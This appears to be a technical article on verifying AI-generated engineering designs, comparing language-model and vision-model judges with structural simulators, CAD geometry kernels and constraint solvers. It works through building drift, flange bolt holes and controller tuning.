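| Stronger language model | 72 of 180 (40.00%) | 41 of 72 (56.94%) | 31 (17.22%) | 45.19% |

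More than half of the designs that each language model approved broke at least one limit. The stronger model approved fewer designs, but about the same share of them were faulty. Each share has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points, so the small difference between them is not meaningful. Both shares depend on how many faulty designs the loop proposes as well as on the judge.

The program's score of zero is guaranteed, because the same calculation is used to accept a design and to check it afterwards. Its 77.78% measures how often the search found a design that passed. These 60 buildings were also harder than average, accounting for 33 of PE-Loop's 34 failures with this language model in the main comparison.

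Leniency alone cannot explain the results, because the language models also approved far fewer designs than the structural program. A judge in this loop must also report which constraints a design violates. If it wrongly reports that a building twists too much, the proposing model may add a wall to stop the twisting and leave the real problem, such as drift, uncorrected. The loop spent nearly half of its evaluations on such misdirected repairs. It was also slower with language models as judges, taking 238 seconds with the first and 343 with the second, versus 111 with the structural program.

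### A missing calculation or a lack of attention

The judges received the brief, the code limits and the design parameters, but no output from the simulator. To find the drift, a judge would have had to calculate from the column size, beam proportions and number of cores how the whole frame bends, which a structural engineer would normally do with software. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a missing calculation at least as much as any inattention by the judges, and it's unsurprising that a stronger model did no better.

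Putting the calculated demands next to the limits in the judge's prompt would test its attention. The judges that ranked antennas in the previous section had such a table and agreed fairly closely with people. A judge of buildings would only need to recognize that 0.130% is more than 0.125%, although a program can make that comparison with less computation and without mistakes.

A judge can also run the calculation itself. Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) tested this with six recent Claude and GPT models in *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*. Other AI agents had edited antibody sequences under requirements for properties that standard software can measure. The judges had that software, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of fixed programs on 1,900 checks per judge. All six judges found every violation, and five raised no false alarms, though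 one of those five declined to judge 12% of the cases. About 5% of the violations reported by the sixth, GPT-5.6 Luna, were false.

A judge with the right tools can therefore be as reliable as a program when each requirement corresponds to a measurement, but only if it uses those tools. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether to trust the answers of programs that other models had written to simulate processes such as loan applications. The judges could run each program before deciding, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in only 41.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 50. They decided the rest by reading. Haiku still trusted few wrong answers (8 of roughly 630), but most of the answers were correct.

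*Vibe Building* also provides some evidence on access to tools, comparing PE-Loop with four general agents: Codex, Claude Code, Openclaw and DeepSeek Harness. Each agent could call the structural program up to 15 times, the same limit as PE-Loop, but decided for itself when to stop and what to submit. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a compliant design for the 130 buildings.

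| Language model | PE-Loop | Weakest of the four agents | Best of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3 | 73.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4 | 14.1 | 65.9 |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9 | 69.5 | 86.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 54.1 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all four agents scored far above the 20.56% the same model achieved as a judge without the simulator. The 60 buildings in the experiment without the simulator were harder, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. With GLM 5.2 Fast, three of the four agents did better than PE-Loop. A language model that can consult the physics engine may therefore be quite good at deciding when a design is finished.

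PE-Loop's advantage is that its results depend much less on the language model. However, some of the agents' worst results are weak evidence about their judgment. Openclaw with Kimi K3, for example, ran out of time on 93% of its attempts. The table also counts compliant designs rather than false approvals, so it cannot replace a test of a judge that can use the simulator.

### Retrying until something passes

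A loop that keeps trying until the judge accepts a design gives the judge many opportunities to make a mistake. As an illustration, suppose a system proposes five faulty designs in a row and the judge has a 20% chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

The judge is right about four faulty designs in five, but it approves a faulty building two times out of three.

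In practice, some of the candidates will be sound. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance that the process ends with a sound one. Let p be the share of candidates that are sound, t the chance that the judge accepts a sound candidate and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts any given candidate is a = tp + f(1 − p). With up to N independent attempts,

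P(sound design accepted) = (tp / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so more attempts turn refusals into acceptances. But the first factor, the share of acceptances that are correct, stays the same however many attempts there are.

The next table applies the formula to the imaginary judge from the first section, which accepts 90% of sound designs and 30% of wrong ones. In this example, 10% of the candidates are sound.

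| Attempts allowed | Ends with a sound design | Ends with a wrong design | Ends with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% | 64% |
| 4 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| 10 | 25% | 74% | 1% |

Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this for computer programs, using a small set of tests to decide whether to accept a program and a larger set to check whether it was correct. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. Problems that needed many attempts also tended to be hard, so late acceptances were more likely to be wrong. For a building, a wrong approval is usually far worse than another attempt.

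The 67% in the illustration assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. If a judge either accepts all five faulty designs or rejects all five, the chance that it accepts any is only 20%. But when mistakes are correlated, asking the same judge again, or asking another, does little to catch them. In the mathematics test, replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

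PE-Loop's candidates are not independent either, because it searches for the smallest column that passes. Even a slightly lenient judge can lead it to an unsafe design. Suppose a building needs columns of at least 1.10 m and the judge accepts anything from 1.00 m upwards. The judge is right about 43 of the 45 sizes, but the search chooses 1.00 m, one of the two it gets wrong. High accuracy on a fixed set of designs therefore doesn't guarantee that the search will find a safe one.

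### A beam rule outside the loop

The structural program can also accept a design that breaks the building code if nobody has included the relevant rule. The researchers checked one such rule after the search had finished. It requires a beam's clear span (the distance between the faces of its columns) to be at least four times the beam's depth, because short, deep beams tend to fail suddenly in an earthquake.

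Unless the language model changes the beam proportions, PE-Loop makes each beam 0.8 times as deep as the column is wide. If the column centres are 6 m apart and the columns are b metres wide, the rule becomes

(6 − b) / (0.8 × b) ≥ 4, so b ≤ 6 / 4.2 = 1.43 m.

A 1.40 m column gives a ratio of 4.11, which meets the rule, while a 1.45 m column gives 3.92, which breaks it. Widening the column lowers the ratio because it makes the beam deeper and the gap between columns shorter. It also makes the building stiffer, which is why PE-Loop tries wider columns before it adds a core or a wall.

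With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PE-Loop produced 356 designs that passed every check in the loop, but only 181 of them (50.84%) met the beam rule. The four general agents did somewhat better, at 62% to 65%. The drone example had the same weakness, since a solver could not find the conflict until somebody added the rule about power.

The beam rule is also the only rule of its kind that the researchers checked. They left out a minimum column width because it depends on an earthquake grade that some of the building codes don't define, and a limit on column compression because their software doesn't output the forces in individual members. The constraints they list for the loop mostly concern the stiffness and stability of the whole building, so a design could presumably pass with a beam or column that is too weak.

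A similar gap appears in *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark of 150 structural engineering tasks. Agents with only general tools passed the check on the structural model in 87.0% of outcomes but completed the whole task in 22.0%.

### Earthquake and wind records kept for the end

PE-Loop's search mostly uses simplified loads. For the final verification, the researchers simulated each design under loads that vary over time, which the search had not used. The earthquake check uses one real recording, chosen from a set of 44 to suit the building and site and scaled to the strength the building code requires. The wind check applies three ten-minute wind records and measures drift and, in buildings taller than 150 m, the top floor's acceleration.

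Of PE-Loop's 356 passing designs, 237 passed the earthquake check and 273 passed the wind check. Only 139 passed both and met the beam rule, which is 35.64% of all 390 attempts. Some failures are to be expected because the search deliberately picks the smallest column that passes, which leaves little spare strength. The researchers did not run these checks on the designs that the language-model judges accepted, so some of the 37 compliant ones might also have failed.

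These checks test new loads on the same model of the building. They treat the frame as elastic, meaning it springs back undamaged, and shake it in one direction only. The researchers did not have the real floor plan for most of the buildings, so they assumed a rectangle 1.3 times as long as it is wide. If that shape is wrong for a building, the loop, the final checks and the beam rule all share the error. An error in the simulation code would also affect the loop and the final checks.

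### The cost of adding the rule

The researchers then added the beam rule to the loop. Before each evaluation, the system makes the beams shallow enough to meet the rule and excludes columns so wide that no permitted beam could meet it. For columns 6 m apart and 2 m wide, the clear span is 4 m, so the beam may be at most 1 m deep instead of the usual 1.6 m. This constraint check only tests dimensions against a stated rule, so it does not use any of the 15 evaluations. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model they tested it with.

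| Out of 390 attempts | Original loop | With the beam rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check in the loop | 356 (91.28%) | 240 (61.54%) |
| Also met the beam rule | 181 (46.41%) | 240 (61.54%) |
| Passed the loop and the earthquake check | 237 (60.77%) | 202 (51.79%) |
| Passed the loop and the wind check | 273 (70.00%) | 209 (53.59%) |
| Passed everything | 139 (35.64%) | 177 (45.38%) |

The pass rate in the loop fell by nearly 30 points because many buildings had met the other limits only with thick columns and deep beams. But the share that passed everything rose by almost 10 points, and average concrete use fell from 5,610 to 5,032 m³. A developer who looked only at the pass rate in the loop would conclude that the rule had made the system worse.

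Approvals from the new loop were also more reliable. About 84% of the designs it approved passed the earthquake check, compared with 67% before, perhaps because the buildings that dropped out were the hardest. More than half of all attempts still failed at least one check.

### A similar loop for beams, trusses and frames

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a related system and was published two months before *Vibe Building*. The system designs smaller structures and was tested on 44 beams, trusses and low frames. A structural program calculates stresses and deflections, and a code checker compares them with the limits. If a design fails, the language model receives the size of each violation and an instruction for fixing it, for example that the deflection is 21% too large and the section should be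 deeper. The model has up to ten rounds to correct the design.

The share of compliant designs rose from 56.8% without the loop to 98.6% with it. Without the loop, a single prompt, a single agent with all the tools and a team of five agents all scored exactly 56.8%, so in this test access to the tools made no difference until the system had to act on their results. Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not change compliance either, though Luo and colleagues tested this on only five structures.

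The system also gives each design a quality score out of 100, but any violation of the code caps the score at 60. The bookshelf's rubric had no such rule.

About six of the 440 runs with the loop ended without a compliant design, all of them for frames. The system could resize the members but not rearrange them, and no size made these designs compliant. It marked them as failed, listed the remaining violations and left the decision to an engineer. PE-Loop can add cores and walls in such cases, but it often finds no solution.

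Luo and colleagues report an independent check of their structural program, while *Vibe Building* does not report one. They ran ten standard cases and compared the results with textbook formulas or with separate models in ANSYS, a commercial simulation package. The results agreed to within 1% for the simple beams and within 2% to 3% for the other structures. This is good evidence that the program calculates these cases correctly. But the 98.6% figure covers only the rules in the code checker, and the same checker ran the loop and measured its success.

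## CAD parts and assemblies judged from pictures and measured by geometry programs

PE-Loop's structural program calculates how a frame bends, but it assumes that the beams and columns meet. In a machine part or a piece of furniture designed by a language model, the pieces may not even meet. In computer-aided design (CAD), the model usually writes a short program, often with a Python library called CadQuery. Software called a geometry kernel then runs the program and constructs the part's exact shape. A developer can check the result by showing pictures of it to a vision-language model or by measuring the part with a program.

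### What a picture leaves out

The kernel stores a part as a set of exactly defined faces and the edges where they meet. In a closed solid, every edge belongs to two faces. If you delete the bottom face of a cube, four edges each belong to only one face. The shape is then an open surface with no definite volume, and a workshop can't make it, but from above it still looks like a cube.

The kernel can also calculate the volume that two parts share, which should be zero, and the smallest distance between them. The table lists four invented faults.

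| Fault | What a rendered view shows | What a geometry program finds |
|---|---|---|
| A 40 mm cube has a sealed 20 mm cavity inside | An ordinary cube | Volume of 56,000 mm³ instead of 64,000 mm³ |
| A 0.1 mm gap separates an arm from a 300 mm frame | At 800 pixels across, a gap a quarter of a pixel wide | Two separate bodies, 0.1 mm apart |
| A 10.2 mm peg sits 20 mm deep in a 10 mm hole | A peg in a hole | A shared volume of 63 mm³ |
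| A box has no bottom face | From above, a complete box | Four edges that belong to only one face |

A measurement is useful only if you have something to compare it with. The kernel can report that a cube has a volume of 56,000 mm³, but somebody has to know that the cube should be solid to tell whether that volume is correct. The kernel also reports no error for a closed chair model with its backrest underneath the seat.

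### The case for looking at the part

Pictures can help even a judge that already has measurements. In *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026), Claude Sonnet wrote the CAD programs and Claude Opus judged the parts. The judge received the request, the program, the geometry kernel's measurements and three rendered views. If it rejected a part, the system revised the program, up to five times. A part that was not a closed solid failed regardless of the judge's decision.

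The researchers then removed only the pictures. They measured the error by picking 10,000 points on the surface of the part and 10,000 on a reference solid, then averaging the squared distance from each point to the nearest one on the other surface. On the 25 hardest parts, the mean error rose from 1.42 with the pictures to 49.68 without them.

A few parts with very large errors probably caused most of that rise, since the median error over all 100 parts was 0.48 with or without pictures. If 24 of the 25 hardest parts had kept an error of 1.42, one part with an error of about 1,200 would have raised the mean to 49.68. Barkley and colleagues describe the results on the 75 easier parts as comparable, but their averages imply that the mean error on those parts also rose, from about 0.5 to roughly 8.

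Measurements alone could let such a part through. For example, a bracket with its upright in the middle of the base has the same outside dimensions and volume as one with its upright at the end, though anyone who looks at the two can tell them apart.

This experiment compared a judge that had measurements and pictures with one that had only measurements. It did not include a judge with only pictures, so it doesn't show that looking can replace measuring. Even the judge with both passed a quadcopter frame that had small gaps between the arms and the hub. The frame's volume overlapped the reference by 98.5%. If the gaps go all the way through, a program that counts separate bodies would have found five instead of one.

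Other studies compare the judge with people. In *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and professional industrial designers pass or fail the same CAD models. The two agreed on 93.37% of the models. Both failed most of them, so a judge that failed every model would have agreed with the designers about 66% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still high, at about 0.85. The designers failed roughly one in ten of the models that GPT-5 passed. In the researchers' usual procedure, the designers review GPT-5's verdicts, so the two sets of verdicts may not be fully independent. The comparison also includes no measurements of the models, so a gap that both GPT-5 and the designers overlooked would count as agreement.

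In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues compared AI judges with individual experts on concept sketches, including 934 sketches of milk frothers. Four of the five judges saw descriptions of nine other designs with the experts' ratings before rating new ones from 1 to 6, and the fifth saw no examples. The strongest judge, which used OpenAI's o3, agreed with the experts on creativity and drawing quality more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This was easier to achieve on creativity because the two experts' ratings differed by an average of 1.26 points and had a kappa of only 0.24 in one run.

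The same judge did worst on usefulness, the quality closest to whether a milk frother would work. Even if it matched the experts perfectly, that would show only that it shares their opinion of an early idea, since a sketch has no exact dimensions to check.

### Better geometry, same visual score

Gong and colleagues also listed about 500 geometric relations in 280 test designs, such as a tabletop resting on its legs, and had a program check whether each one held. The average design satisfied 38% of its relations when GPT-5 wrote the CAD code directly, and 66% when GPT-5 first set out the parts and their relations in a graph.

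The visual score hardly changed. GPT-5, now acting as the judge, gave the direct designs an average of 0.620 and the graph-based designs 0.627. Its score for spatial relations fell slightly, from 0.735 to 0.720. On a second set of requests, the visual average improved a little more, from 0.652 to 0.686, while the share of relations satisfied rose from 40% to 58%.

People who used the same scoring guidelines didn't see much difference either. Ten volunteers with design experience scored a sample of the first set, and the averages were 0.631 and 0.633. But when 40 other people with CAD experience were asked to pick the most geometrically plausible design from seven systems, they chose GPT-5's graph-based version 5.2% of the time and its direct version 0.4% of the time. Most of the other votes went to the researchers' own trained models. This suggests that people can see some of these faults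 when asked about geometry, and that a general quality score partly hides them.

In *VIGOR*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between appearance and feasibility in factory layouts. Their systems place eleven devices, such as a robot and a storage rack, in a work area of 7.5 by 7 metres. A program applies 94 checks for collisions, clearances, the boundary and the main aisle. GPT-5.6 Terra looks at a plan of the layout and gives it up to five points for usability and organisation.

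| System | Layouts that passed every check | Visual judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR without its repair step | 14.57% | 4.15 |
| VIGOR | 96.86% | 4.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.00% | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.00% | 3.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.71% | 3.43 |

The repair step moves devices until they satisfy the rules. It made most of the layouts feasible and very slightly lowered their visual score. The judge was following its prompt, which tells it not to measure exact distances because a figure is not reliable enough for that. Wang and colleagues therefore report the visual score separately and leave it out of the overall score.

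The judge's average scores for the systems had a correlation of 0.98 with human ratings. Some systems produced hardly any usable layouts and scored near zero, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Despite its close agreement with people, the judge gave 3.90 out of 5 to a system that produced no feasible layouts.

Even without the visual score, the overall score hides infeasible designs. It averages feasibility with structure, geometry and function, so Claude Sonnet 5 got 52.57 out of 100, close to GPT-5.5's 55.09.

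*VisCAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a visual judge's score for single parts and their measured overlap with a reference solid. On one set of 300 tasks, the paper's own model had the best overlap, but the judge scored it 81.8 out of 100, below GPT-5.5's 87.7. Neither score shows whether a part would fit a real machine. The program rescales each part before calculating the overlap, so a bracket twice the correct size could still get a perfect overlap score.

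### Missing faces in an open shell

Some faults are barely visible in a picture, or not visible at all. In *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested judges on meshes, which are surfaces made of many small flat faces. They removed some faces from copies of meshes made by two generators, then asked a vision-language model whether the original or the damaged copy was better.

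The judge compared intact meshes with versions that had missing faces. One generator makes closed meshes, in which missing faces leave visible holes, and the judge chose the intact version in 80% of pairs. The other generator makes open shells, and the judge chose the intact version in only 40% of 50 pairs, which is consistent with guessing. A score based on the geometry was always better for the intact mesh.

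A second judge agreed with the first on 82% of the open-shell pairs, so their agreement was no sign that they could see the damage. Both judges are small open models and the pictures were only 256 pixels across, so a larger model with sharper pictures might do better. Asaria and colleagues set this result aside as confounded because the missing faces are hardly visible at that size. That is reasonable for a study of perceived quality, but the poor visibility also makes the result a good example of a defect that is hard to detect from a picture.

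They treat the judge as the standard and advise against training generators on geometry scores, since a generator could raise its score without making better-looking meshes. That makes sense for video game scenery, but in 3D printing a missing face can spoil the object whether or not anyone can see it.

### Measured joints and a visual verdict on function

In *MUSE*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a program to check the geometry and a visual judge to assess only the object's function. Their benchmark has 106 designs, mostly furniture and other everyday objects. For each design, it lists the parts, which parts connect, and each joint's type and required clearance.

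Many of the joints are a tenon in a socket. The program looks for flat faces on two different parts that point towards each other, are parallel to within 1° and are no more than 3 mm apart. If four such pairs surround a tenon, it calculates

clearance = width of the socket − width of the tenon

in both directions. A 20 mm tenon in a 20.3 mm socket has a clearance of 0.3 mm. A negative clearance means that the tenon is too big.

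The visual judge receives the specification and four line drawings with hidden edges shown as dashed lines. It decides whether the object has what it needs for its purpose and whether it looks stable. The table gives the percentage of the 106 designs that passed each check.

| Model | Program runs | Valid geometry | Judged functional | Judged stable | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
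| GPT-6 Astra | 99.06 | 89.62 | 86.79 | 84.91 | 57.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.36 | 66.04 | 51.89 | 52.83 | 34.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.42 | 58.49 | 43.40 | 42.45 | 23.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.09 | 56.60 | 47.17 | 45.28 | 22.64 |

For GPT-6 Astra, the judge found 92 designs functional and 90 stable, so at least 76 were both. Only 61 passed every check, so at least 15 designs satisfied the visual judge but failed a check run by a program. Weaker models often produced overlapping parts. Of the 81 designs that Claude Opus 4.7 built, 17 had this fault.

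The clearances in GPT-6 Astra's joints were off by an average of 0.33 mm. The benchmark's reference table gives milling a precision of 0.05 to 0.10 mm, so a 0.33 mm error can decide whether a joint is tight or loose. The average covers only joints that the program could match and measure, which can make a weak model look better than it is. MiniMax M2.7 had the smallest average error, 0.20 mm, but fewer than 5% of its designs passed every check.

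An earlier version of the benchmark seems to have relied much more on the visual judge. Its subtitle was "Benchmarking Manufacturable, Functional, and Assemblable Text-to-CAD Generation", and a grading prompt still in the appendix probably dates from it. Under that prompt, the judge assesses six things from pictures, including the connections between parts, the type of joint, the tolerance and whether a workshop could make the object. It judges tolerance by comparing the visible seams with those in a reference picture, but in a drawing 1,000 pixels wide, a 0.1 mm gap in a 500 mm chair takes up a fifth of a pixel. Dong and colleagues now measure joints directly because, they say, rendered views can obscure them.

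For whole designs, the remaining visual verdicts correlated with those of four human raters at 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5.5. The comparison covered only 20 designs, so the true value behind a correlation of 0.84 could be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.94, and the order of the three judges means little. The human raters were also judging rendered designs, and nobody built the objects or tested them under load.

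The program also misses some problems. It checks the parts only in their final positions, so it would accept a shelf that fits exactly inside a cabinet but is too wide to go through the opening.

### Four levels of checks on a flange

Singh and Dubey, in *CADEngBench*, go further and test whether a part still works after somebody changes it. Their benchmark has 40 CAD tasks and checks each answer at four levels. A flange, the flat disc that bolts a shaft to a machine, can illustrate them. The dimensions below come from a shaft coupling in *CADSmith*'s benchmark:

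- The flange is 50 mm in diameter and 10 mm thick, with a 14 mm hole for the shaft.
- The hub, a cylinder that rises from the middle of the flange, is 28 mm in diameter.
- Six bolt holes, each 6.5 mm in diameter, have their centres 19 mm from the centre of the flange.

**Level 0: does it build?** The program has to run and produce a valid solid. A disc without any bolt holes would pass.

At **level 1**, the geometry has to match the request. The disc should have a volume of 16,105 mm³. If the bolt holes stop halfway through, the disc looks the same from above, but its volume is 17,100 mm³. Dong and colleagues found this kind of error in designs by GPT-5.5, which typically included the right number of holes but sometimes made them too shallow.

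**Level 2** tests whether the design survives changes. Suppose an engineer enlarges the flange to 60 mm and the hub to 36 mm. If the program fixes the holes 19 mm from the centre, they now cut into the hub, which reaches 18 mm. A better program places the holes halfway between the hub and the rim, so they move to 24 mm. A picture of the original flange cannot show which program produced it. Level 2 also uses the solver Z3 to check the design against written constraints.

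**Level 3: does it satisfy the physics?** This level uses closed-form physics, meaning formulas that give an answer directly, without a simulation. If the coupling has to transmit a torque of 100 N·m and the six bolts share it equally, each bolt carries

100,000 N·mm / (6 × 19 mm) = 877 N.

A 6 mm bolt has a cross-section of about 28 mm², so the stress is 31 N/mm², which an ordinary steel bolt can easily bear. A judge that sees only a picture can't calculate this stress because the picture doesn't show the torque. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) notes that visual evaluation does not verify a part's structural integrity. Parts with complicated shapes or uneven loads need a finite-element simulation.

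CADCoder, a model specialised in CAD code, passed level 0 on 39 of the 40 tasks but level 2 on only 2, and it passed the whole test on 1. Checking only that the code ran would have made it look nearly perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the five models, passing the whole test on 22 tasks. Singh and Dubey say current systems fail mainly at level 2. *CADEngBench* (2026), a different benchmark with the same name, reported similar results for assemblies, with plausible predictions that failed to recover how the parts were meant to join.

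### A solver on the bolt holes

To write out the constraints on the flange, let r be the distance in millimetres from the centre of the flange to the centre of each bolt hole, and let w be the minimum width of metal allowed beside a hole. The radii are 3.25 mm for each hole, 14 mm for the hub and 25 mm for the flange.

- Metal between hole and hub: r − 3.25 ≥ 14 + w
- Metal between hole and rim: r + 3.25 ≤ 25 − w
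- Metal between neighbouring holes: r − 6.5 ≥ w

The third formula is so short because the centres of six evenly spaced holes are exactly r apart.

If w is 1.5 mm, the first two constraints require r to be between 18.75 and 20.25. The solver reports that the constraints are satisfiable and can return r = 19 as an example. If w is 3 mm, r must be at least 20.25 and at most 18.75, so the solver reports a contradiction. With deletion filtering, it can also show that the first two constraints conflict and that the third is not involved.

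The engineer can then see that there are only 11 mm between the hub and the rim, while a hole with 3 mm of metal on each side needs 12.5 mm. A 53 mm flange, a 25 mm hub or 5 mm holes would each solve the problem. The original flange looks fine in a picture because every hole has some metal around it.

But the solver knows nothing about the bolts. Holes of 6.5 mm suit 6 mm bolts, and a standard washer for such a bolt is 12 mm across. To lie flat on the flange, the washer needs 6 mm of space in every direction from the centre of the hole:

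- Washer clears the hub: r − 6 ≥ 14, so r ≥ 20
- Washer stays on the flange: r + 6 ≤ 25, so r ≤ 19

No hole position satisfies both washer constraints, so the solver rejects every position once it includes them. Without them, and with w at 1.5 mm, it had accepted r = 19 mm, where the washer would have to sit 1 mm inside the hub. The benchmark's coupling has its holes at exactly 19 mm, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would get full marks for a part that does not take standard washers.

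Missing requirements also affect the model that designs the part. When Singh and Dubey gave models their least detailed prompts, 1 of 60 attempts passed the whole test, compared with 20 of 60 for the most detailed. Some of the failed attempts may have been sensible designs that broke a requirement the prompt left out. If the checker lacks the requirement instead, as with the washers, a faulty design passes.

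## Designs graded by simulation, and simulations that are themselves wrong

The stress in the flange's bolts came from one short formula, but a temperature controller or an amplifier usually needs a simulation because its parts affect one another over time. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark that runs language models' designs in simulators and other test programs.

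EngDesign has 101 tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures, analogue circuits and operating systems. Each task has a brief, a scoring rubric, a test program and a reference design that meets every requirement. The reference design shows that the task is feasible, but a model's design can be quite different and still pass.

### A temperature controller from brief to score

In one task, steam heats a stirred tank of liquid, and the model has to design a controller for the steam valve. The brief shows how the temperature responds when the valve opens a little. It completes 28.3% of its rise after 23 seconds and 63.2% after 36 seconds. The model first has to describe this response with a delay θ, before anything happens, and a time constant τ, which sets the speed of the rise:

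share of the rise completed = 1 − e^(−(t − θ)/τ)

This formula gives 28.3% at t = θ + τ/3 and 63.2% at t = θ + τ. Therefore τ = 1.5 × (36 − 23) = 19.5 s and θ = 36 − 19.5 = 16.5 s.

The controller then has to meet four requirements. After the target temperature changes, the liquid's temperature may overshoot by at most 10% and must settle within 150 seconds. The other two requirements guard against growing oscillations. The gain margin must be at least 7 dB, which means the controller could react 2.2 times as strongly before the system became unstable. The phase margin must be at least 60°, which leaves room for extra delay.

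One common type of controller sets the valve according to the current temperature error and the error accumulated so far:

valve setting = K × (error + accumulated error / τ)

The table shows what the tank formula predicts for three values of K. The temperature counts as settled once it stays within 2% of the target.

| K | Gain margin | Phase margin | Overshoot | Settling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
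| 0.35 | 14.5 dB | 73° | 0% | 158 s | Too slow |
| 0.59 | 10.0 dB | 61° | 4% | 100 s | Passes |
| 0.80 | 7.3 dB | 51° | 18% | 123 s | Overshoots, and phase margin too small |

Any K from about 0.37 to 0.61 meets all four requirements, and other types of controller can meet them too. A judge that compared answers with a reference value of 0.59 might reject 0.45, even though 0.45 meets the requirements. EngDesign's program instead reads the numbers from the model's answer, simulates the controller and tests each requirement. It then gives a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log of the results.

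### Pass rates and partial credit

Guo and colleagues tested twelve models, with three attempts per task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.38%, and GPT-4o's was 15.68%. Their average scores were much higher, at 48.98 and 36.74, because a design can earn points without meeting every requirement. No model passed any attempt at an analogue circuit task, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 31 points on those tasks. The bookshelf that scored 0.8 had the same problem, but Guo and colleagues also report the pass rate.

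Feedback from the test programs helped o3 on a subset of 71 tasks. The model received its previous design and the evaluation results before each new attempt, and its pass rate reached almost 60% after ten rounds, although the analogue circuits still failed.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer results are hard to compare with them. Einsia's *Frontier-Eng* has 47 engineering tasks in which a model repeatedly edits its code using feedback from a fixed checking program. Among eight models, GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63, but ranks don't show how many designs worked. Wizwand's *SOTA Engineering Design benchmarks and papers with code*, a web page that collects results, lists an average score of 70.6 on "EngDesign Core" for a system called EmbodiedAct, though the share of its designs that passed is probably lower.

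### Assumptions in the grading

Some EngDesign tasks still depend on a reference answer. One asks for the length of a robot's path around obstacles and the likely error "between your result and the standard answer". OpenAI's o4-mini gave 49.96 m, which is the straight-line distance, and estimated its error at about 0.05 m. If the task had asked for the path itself, a program could have checked it for collisions.

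People can also make mistakes when they analyse a design. In another control task, o4-mini calculated a controller and then simplified it:

(17.96s + 17.04) / (3.3166s) = (5.414s + 5.137) / s

Guo and colleagues count the simplification as an error that changes the controller's gain. But the model divided the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the controller is the same apart from rounding. A simulation would show practically the same response for both versions.

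In a third example, the program's verdict may depend on an assumption that the designer never saw. The brief requires a small robot that can reach 3 m/s, climb a 10° slope and cruise for half an hour. The model chose a mass of 15 kg, wheels 0.15 m across, a gear ratio of 8 and a 10 Wh battery. According to Guo and colleagues, this design does not meet all the requirements. By the brief's figures, however, it reaches 3.9 m/s and uses about 3.5 Wh for the cruise. The climb takes 2.08 N·m of torque at the wheels, and the motor supplies 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 N·m. The robot fails if the grader multiplies that torque by the motor's 80% efficiency, which leaves 1.92 N·m, but the brief doesn't specify whether the efficiency applies to torque.

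### Three tests for a simulation

A simulation can finish and produce a smooth plot even if its equations, units, mesh or boundary conditions are wrong. The mesh is the set of small pieces into which the program divides an object, and the boundary conditions describe what happens at the object's edges. Mathematicians have long had tests that catch some of these errors.

Take a metal rod 1 m long. A heater warms it, most strongly in the middle, and ice keeps both ends at 0 °C. Once the temperature T has stopped changing, it follows the equation

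T″ = −987 × sin(πx)

where x is the distance from one end and T″ is the curvature of the temperature profile. The exact solution is T = 100 × sin(πx), so the middle of the rod is at 100 °C.

**Is the problem well posed?** A problem is well posed if it has a solution, has only one, and its solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. The rod with ice at both ends meets all three conditions. If insulation replaced the ice, heat could not escape and the temperature would rise forever, so there would be no steady solution. If the simulation instead specified only how much heat leaves each end, and the total matched the heat supplied, there would be infinitely many solutions, because adding 50 °C everywhere to one solution gives another. A program might return one of these without a warning.

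**Does the answer converge?** A computer can approximate the equation by dividing the rod into segments of length h. At each point between two segments, it requires

(T_left − 2T + T_right) / h² = −987 × sin(πx).

With two segments, the only such point is in the middle, and both its neighbours are at 0 °C. The equation becomes −2T / 0.25 = −987, which gives T = 123.4 °C. The table shows the results for finer meshes.

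| Segments | Temperature in the middle | Change from the previous row | Actual error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 123.4 °C | – | 23.4 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 105.3 °C | 18.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
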